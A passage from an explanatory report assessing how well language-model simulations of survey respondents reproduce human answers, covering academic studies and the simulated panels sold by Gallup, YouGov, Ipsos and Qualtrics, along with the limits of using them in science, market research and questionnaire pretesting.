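The 2026 revision by Park and colleagues is more encouraging. They measured eight distortions, some different from those above, and found that adding interviews and survey answers to a demographic persona reduced them by a median of 53.5%. The extra information didn't reduce excessive rationality in games played for money. The better-informed agents also agreed more often with the person they simulated (73%) than with an agent that had no personal information (64%).

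But these agents had an easier test. When they answered a General Social Survey question, their prompts contained the person's answers to most of the rest of the survey. Someone's views on one kind of government spending are a good guide to their views on another. Peng and colleagues' twins had to answer questions from new studies, which is closer to how a company or researcher would want to use them.

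The last distortion matters most for science. People tend to stick with an option already chosen for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. If so, simulated participants may confirm famous findings but miss the same behavior in unfamiliar settings, where an experiment would be most informative.

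Researchers may not be able to spot such errors by judgment alone. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both people and twins. The actual effect fell within the experts' range of uncertainty in all five experiments for people, but in only two for the twins.

### How much depends on the researcher's choices

Researchers make many choices when they set up a simulation. Cummins tested how much these choices matter, using 85 people's real answers to two psychological scales. One measured gut feelings toward Black and white Americans, and the other measured belief that people generally get what they deserve. Cummins combined nine models with various settings, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of grouping the questions to make 252 versions of the same simulation.

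Cummins checked each version against the human data to see whether it ranked the participants correctly, reproduced the spread of their answers, and matched the relationship between the two scales. The versions differed substantially on all three, and those that did well on one often did poorly on another. The best setup for ranking people may therefore be a bad one for estimating how many hold a view.

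In a second study, Cummins repeated the mock interviews that Argyle and colleagues had run with GPT-3, using 66 alternative setups. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher could therefore conclude that simulation works well or hardly at all, depending on which setup they happened to use.

Researchers who analyze human data can also choose the analysis that gives the result they want, but the participants' answers stay the same. In a simulation, changing the prompt produces new answers, and each attempt costs almost nothing. Researchers who already have human data can use it to choose a setup, but those who are simulating because they have none can't tell which setup gives accurate answers. Committing to one before seeing any output would stop them from picking a favorite result, but the setup could still be inaccurate.

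Forecasts of average effects seem less fragile. Vivalt's results changed little with two other prompts, and when the same requests were run twice, the forecasts had an average correlation of 97%. Vivalt used models only to forecast effects, whereas Cummins needed simulated people whose answers related to one another as real people's answers do.

### What the essay's objection covers

Weatherby and Recht reportedly object to simulated people in social science as well as in polls. The reports on their essay don't include a separate argument about science, but their central argument applies equally to a psychologist who questions simulated personas and publishes the answers as a finding about Americans. The studies by Peng and colleagues and by Cummins add the practical objection that the answers may be wrong in ways the psychologist can't detect.

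The objection doesn't apply to Vivalt's forecasts, which nobody presents as participants' answers. Each one predicts the results of a trial with real people and can be checked against those results. Recht approvingly notes the "surprising accuracy" of Vivalt's work in the same passage where he calls language models excellent for prediction. The study by Ashokkumar and colleagues is a less obvious case because it used simulated respondents. But the researchers used them only to predict effects they could check, and Recht has said that such systems needn't model people accurately if they pass their tests.

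Weatherby and Recht's view of a forecast that replaces a trial is harder to infer. Vivalt argues that policymakers often have no trial to consult, so a forecast only has to be better than their own guesses. That is a good argument for using one, but as with simulated polls, researchers would have to keep running some trials to check that the forecasts still worked.

Researchers can also use a model alongside real participants. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) call silicon sampling unreliable as a replacement for people and study ways to add a model's predictions to a human experiment. This approach works on the same principle as survey calibration and could give researchers the same precision with fewer participants.

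Vivalt suggests using the forecasts to decide which trials to run, concentrating on those where the models are least certain and the answer could change a policy. Vivalt also warns economists that a trial may not have been ambitious enough if a model can already forecast its results this well from its plan.

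## Simulated panels sold by polling and market research firms

Market research firms sell simulated respondents mainly to help companies choose which product ideas to test on real people. YouGov, Ipsos and Qualtrics now offer them, and Gallup is studying them. None of the four is known to publish simulated answers as public opinion, though their clients could. The firms describe their simulations as follows:

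| Firm | Human data behind the simulation | Intended use | Published as public opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | In-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its US panel, plus survey answers | Still under study | Gallup rules this out for its own population estimates |
| YouGov | Profiles of individual panel members | One-off studies, such as tests of product ideas | Not intended to replace tracking polls |
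| Ipsos | A survey of 1,000 Americans, for its food version | Early screening of product ideas | No, clients receive scores for products |
| Qualtrics | Past survey answers, used to train its own model | Testing products and messages | Clients decide, and Qualtrics tells them to disclose the AI |

### What the firms promise

Gallup has set the clearest limits. It began interviewing panel members in fall 2025 for a project with Simile, the company founded by three of the researchers behind the Stanford digital twins. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, write that simulated responses will not replace people in Gallup's tracking research. They also promise never to present simulated results in language that implies direct human measurement. Heartland Forward's claim that respondents "report" complications in pregnancy would have broken that rule.

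Marlar and Ritter give no figures, saying only that early results were close enough to human answers to justify more work, particularly on subjects that the interviews had covered. Gallup plans to measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from those subjects and as the interviews get older.

Gallup's promise may not cover everyone who uses its data. Simile advertises a simulation platform "anchored in Gallup's probability-based, nationally representative panel", and Marlar and Ritter don't say whether Simile's other clients must follow the same rules.

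YouGov launched Parallax, which combines simulation with real interviews, in July 2026, according to Daily Research News Online's *YouGov Rolls Out Synthetic / Survey Hybrid 'Parallax'* (2026). Its simulated respondents, or twins, each imitate one member of YouGov's panel. Clients question the twins, then put some or all of the questions to real people, with results in as little as 30 minutes. They can choose the same people whose twins answered. YouGov's chief executive, Stephan Shakespeare, says that with every other simulated product, clients are asked to "trust the AI and hope for the best".

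This partly meets Weatherby and Recht's objection, because real people answer some of the questions. But the check covers only the questions the client chooses. If a client asks the twins 50 questions and checks five, the other 45 results are still untested predictions. YouGov announced Parallax without saying how often the twins' answers match those of the people they are modeled on, although few companies are better placed to produce that figure.

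YouGov also offers a public demonstration that produces simulated reports without automatically checking them against live answers. On the product page, YouGov invites visitors to "Ask any YouGov audience", which could easily suggest that people will answer.

The firms disagree about whether a simulated sample can have a margin of error. In *Teste de conceito com gêmeos digitais*, a paper for Ipsos, Ho, Mu and Duan (2026) write that sampling theory and confidence intervals do not apply to the output of AI models. But Qualtrics, in its user guide *Synthetic Panels*, advises clients to collect about 350 simulated responses for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points. Ipsos is right. The standard formula does give about 5 points for 350 people, but it leaves out the model's own errors.

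### Two accuracy claims

Qualtrics says its model is 12 times more accurate than general-purpose models, a claim that SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated when the panels went on sale in March 2026. The figure comes from a single survey with eight questions about attitudes to Google Search. Qualtrics (2026) compared 518 people with 518 simulated respondents matched on age, gender and how often they used the search engine. The average answers from its own model differed from the human ones by 0.07 standard deviations, while GPT-5's differed by 0.87, about 12 times as much.

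An error of 0.07 is small, but Qualtrics gave GPT-5 little chance to do well. It supplied only the three matching facts and told GPT-5 to return a single number, a method that often works badly. Qualtrics also acknowledges that the questions were particularly well suited to its own model. By June, Qualtrics (2026) was describing its model as 12 times more accurate "in predicting human response to survey research", without mentioning the eight questions.

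In Ipsos's test, Ho and colleagues compared twins with people on 12 food ideas, which Ipsos grades on a five-step scale from low to high. They counted a prediction as a pass if it was within one step of the human grade, and 11 of the 12 passed. But the human grades were all medium, medium high or high, so someone who answered "medium high" every time would have passed all 12 and got five exactly right. The twins got six exactly right.

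People gave none of the 12 ideas a low grade, so this test can't show whether the twins would identify a bad idea, which is a large part of screening. Ho and colleagues also report pass rates of 97% on 30 food ideas and 88% on 16 pet food ideas, under the same lenient rule. These results would be more informative if Ipsos also published the score for guessing the same grade every time.

### The Colgate study

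Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. Most of them worked at PyMC Labs and two at Colgate-Palmolive. They used 57 surveys that a personal care company had run on ideas for new products, one idea per survey. In total, 9,300 Americans rated how likely they were to buy the product, from 1 to 5. The researchers gave GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash each person's known traits, such as age and income, showed the model the same idea, and asked it the same question.

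When GPT-4o had to answer with a number, it usually chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people chose 4 or 5. The researchers therefore let the models reply in their own words and turned each reply into a rating:

1. They wrote five reference sentences, one for each rating, ranging from a purchase being very unlikely to very likely.
2. They used an embedding model to turn the reply and the reference sentences into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
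3. They calculated how similar the reply was to each reference sentence.
4. They subtracted the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, then scaled the results to add up to 100%.

Written as a formula, with s for similarity, the share of the reply that counts toward rating r is:

share(r) = (s(r) − lowest s) / sum of all five (s − lowest s)

Suppose the model replies, "I'd probably buy it if the price is right", and its similarities to the five sentences are 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.46. Subtracting the lowest, 0.30, from each leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.16. Dividing these by their total, 0.50, gives the reply a weight of 8% on a rating of 2, 20% on 3, 40% on 4 and 32% on 5, for an average of 3.96. Without the subtraction, every reply would look like an even spread of ratings because the raw similarities are so close together. Maier and colleagues repeated this with six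 sets of reference sentences and averaged the results.

### What the 90% measures

The study's best-known result is that simulated consumers reached 90% of human reliability. To get this figure, Maier and colleagues repeatedly split the people in each survey into two random halves and compared the average rating that each half gave the product. Across the 57 products, the averages from the two halves had a correlation of roughly 0.8. It wasn't higher because nearly every product scored close to 4, so small chance differences could change their order. The simulated averages had a correlation of about 0.72 with the human ones:

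score = 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.90

So the 90% describes how well the simulation told more appealing products from less appealing ones, compared with how well another group of people would have done. It doesn't mean 90% of the simulated answers were right. Like the Stanford twins' relative accuracy, the score can exceed 100%. A simulation that gave the true average for every product would have a correlation of about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8) and a score of about 112%.

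Maier and colleagues also measured how closely the spread of simulated ratings matched the human spread, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model and method | Ranking score | Match in spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, number only, product shown as an image | 82% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, number only, product described in text | 90% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, free-text reply, image | 90% | 0.88 |
| Gemini, free-text reply, image | 91% | 0.80 |
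| Gemini, free-text reply, image, no personal details | 16% | 0.91 |

GPT-4o could reach 90% with bare numbers, so the free-text method's clearest benefit is a more realistic spread. But a realistic spread is weak evidence that a simulation is useful. When given no personal details, Gemini matched the human spread best but could hardly rank the products. Its ranking score was only 50% even with the most favorable set of reference sentences. People liked almost everything, so a model that always answers 4 or 5 produces a realistic spread whatever the product is.

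The researchers adjusted the reference sentences by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the free-text method may do worse on new ones. The number-only result of 90% didn't depend on those sentences, but it was the best of eight such setups, and the worst scored 68%. A company with no human answers to compare against wouldn't know which setup to choose.

### Why it says nothing about purchases

People in this study rated hypothetical products but didn't buy any, and the simulation was meant to reproduce their ratings. If 700 of 1,000 people say they would buy a new toothpaste and only 100 of them do, a perfect simulation of the survey would also report 700 and overstate sales by as much as the survey did.

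Maier and colleagues acknowledge that simulated consumers cannot fully capture influences on real purchases such as budgets and marketing. Ipsos says that its survey measures correlate with market success, which is a good reason to imitate them, but that evidence comes from people's answers. Ipsos would still have to show that the twins' answers also predict sales. On its product page, *InnoTest with Synthetic Respondents*, Ipsos says that the twins predict "in-market success" but also that it does not recommend them for validating a product concept.

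Simulations don't all err in the same direction. In the Colgate study, simulated consumers were harsher than people about unattractive products. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions in which simulated consumers overstated positive attitudes to brands and agreed with real consumers' brand choices about 79% of the time.

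### Screening ideas in private

The firms' best argument is that screening doesn't require much accuracy. A food company with 300 ideas for snacks can't afford to ask people about all of them. If twins are even moderately good at ranking ideas, their top 30 will be better on average than 30 picked at random, and the company can then test that top 30 on people. Speed may matter more than price, since the $1,900 starting price of an Ipsos project would also buy about 420 interviews on Verasight's cheaper panel.

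Morris and colleagues, whose own simulations did even worse on nonpolitical questions than on political ones, reply that the burden of proof is on the companies selling the technology. Ipsos could fairly answer that it doesn't use one simulation for everything. Ho and colleagues consider general-purpose twins unworkable for market research and built theirs from questions about food. They say Ipsos would have to update the twins if people came to believe that animal fat was healthy. With this approach, each new category needs its own human survey, and another when tastes change.

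Screening can also leave mistakes undetected. The human test should catch ideas that the twins wrongly approve, but nobody tests the ideas they wrongly reject. A company could estimate how often the twins wrongly reject ideas by sending a few randomly chosen rejects to the human panel.

Weatherby and Recht's central argument mostly doesn't apply here. A company that uses twins to choose between snacks is making a prediction for its own use and doesn't claim to report public opinion. The argument about bias still applies, and the bias may hurt customers as well as the company. Maier and colleagues found that the simulation did not consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity, so a company could drop a product that one of those groups would have liked.

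### When private results become public

A company's private simulation result can easily become a public claim. According to Gizmodo, which cites The Wall Street Journal, an executive at the pharmacy chain CVS used Simile's simulation to ask about medicine for pets and concluded that owners don't mind having to give it. This is a harmless working assumption for a company deciding what to stock, but a newspaper report turns it into a finding about pet owners whom nobody asked.

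Qualtrics lists healthcare, where the stakes are higher, among the topics that suit its panels. If a hospital group announced, based on simulated answers, that 70% of patients would accept video appointments, Weatherby and Recht's objection would apply as fully as it did to the maternal health survey. Qualtrics does advise against asking the panels about past behavior, which would exclude questions about what happened to a patient in the hospital.

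Established pollsters also have more to lose than a company like Aaru. Readers know Gallup, YouGov and Ipsos for surveys of real people, so "according to YouGov" suggests that someone was interviewed. If a client published twins' answers under that name, readers who found out might start to doubt YouGov's ordinary polls. Marlar and Ritter acknowledge that the technology could erode public trust.

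Market research and polling may also become harder to distinguish. In August 2025, Ipsos announced a project with Stanford's Politics and Social Change Lab to build synthetic data "twins" for both market and public opinion research, according to Daily Research News Online's *Ipsos and Stanford to Develop Synthetic Data 'Twins'* (2025).

### Trying out a questionnaire

Simulated respondents are easier to defend as a way to test a questionnaire before people see it. Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000 and suggests using simulations to revise the questions first. Argyle and colleagues recommended something similar in 2022. Gallup also sees potential in this, though it refuses to use simulated answers in its published estimates.

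A simulation can cheaply find some faults in survey questions. Suppose a draft survey includes the question "Do you support more government support for carers?" If some personas explain their answers in terms of money and others in terms of training, the researcher can see that the question is ambiguous and rewrite it, even if the personas' opinions are unrealistic.

But pretests are most useful when respondents get stuck, which models rarely do. Qualtrics warns that its synthetic panels don't understand images, videos or links, yet "still successfully complete surveys" that contain them. A person who couldn't see the picture in a question would probably complain. Peng and colleagues' twins also knew more than the people they simulated, so a simulation may have no trouble with a technical term that puzzles half the public. Researchers should therefore take seriously the faults a simulation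 reveals, but still try the questionnaire on a few people before spending the $20,000.
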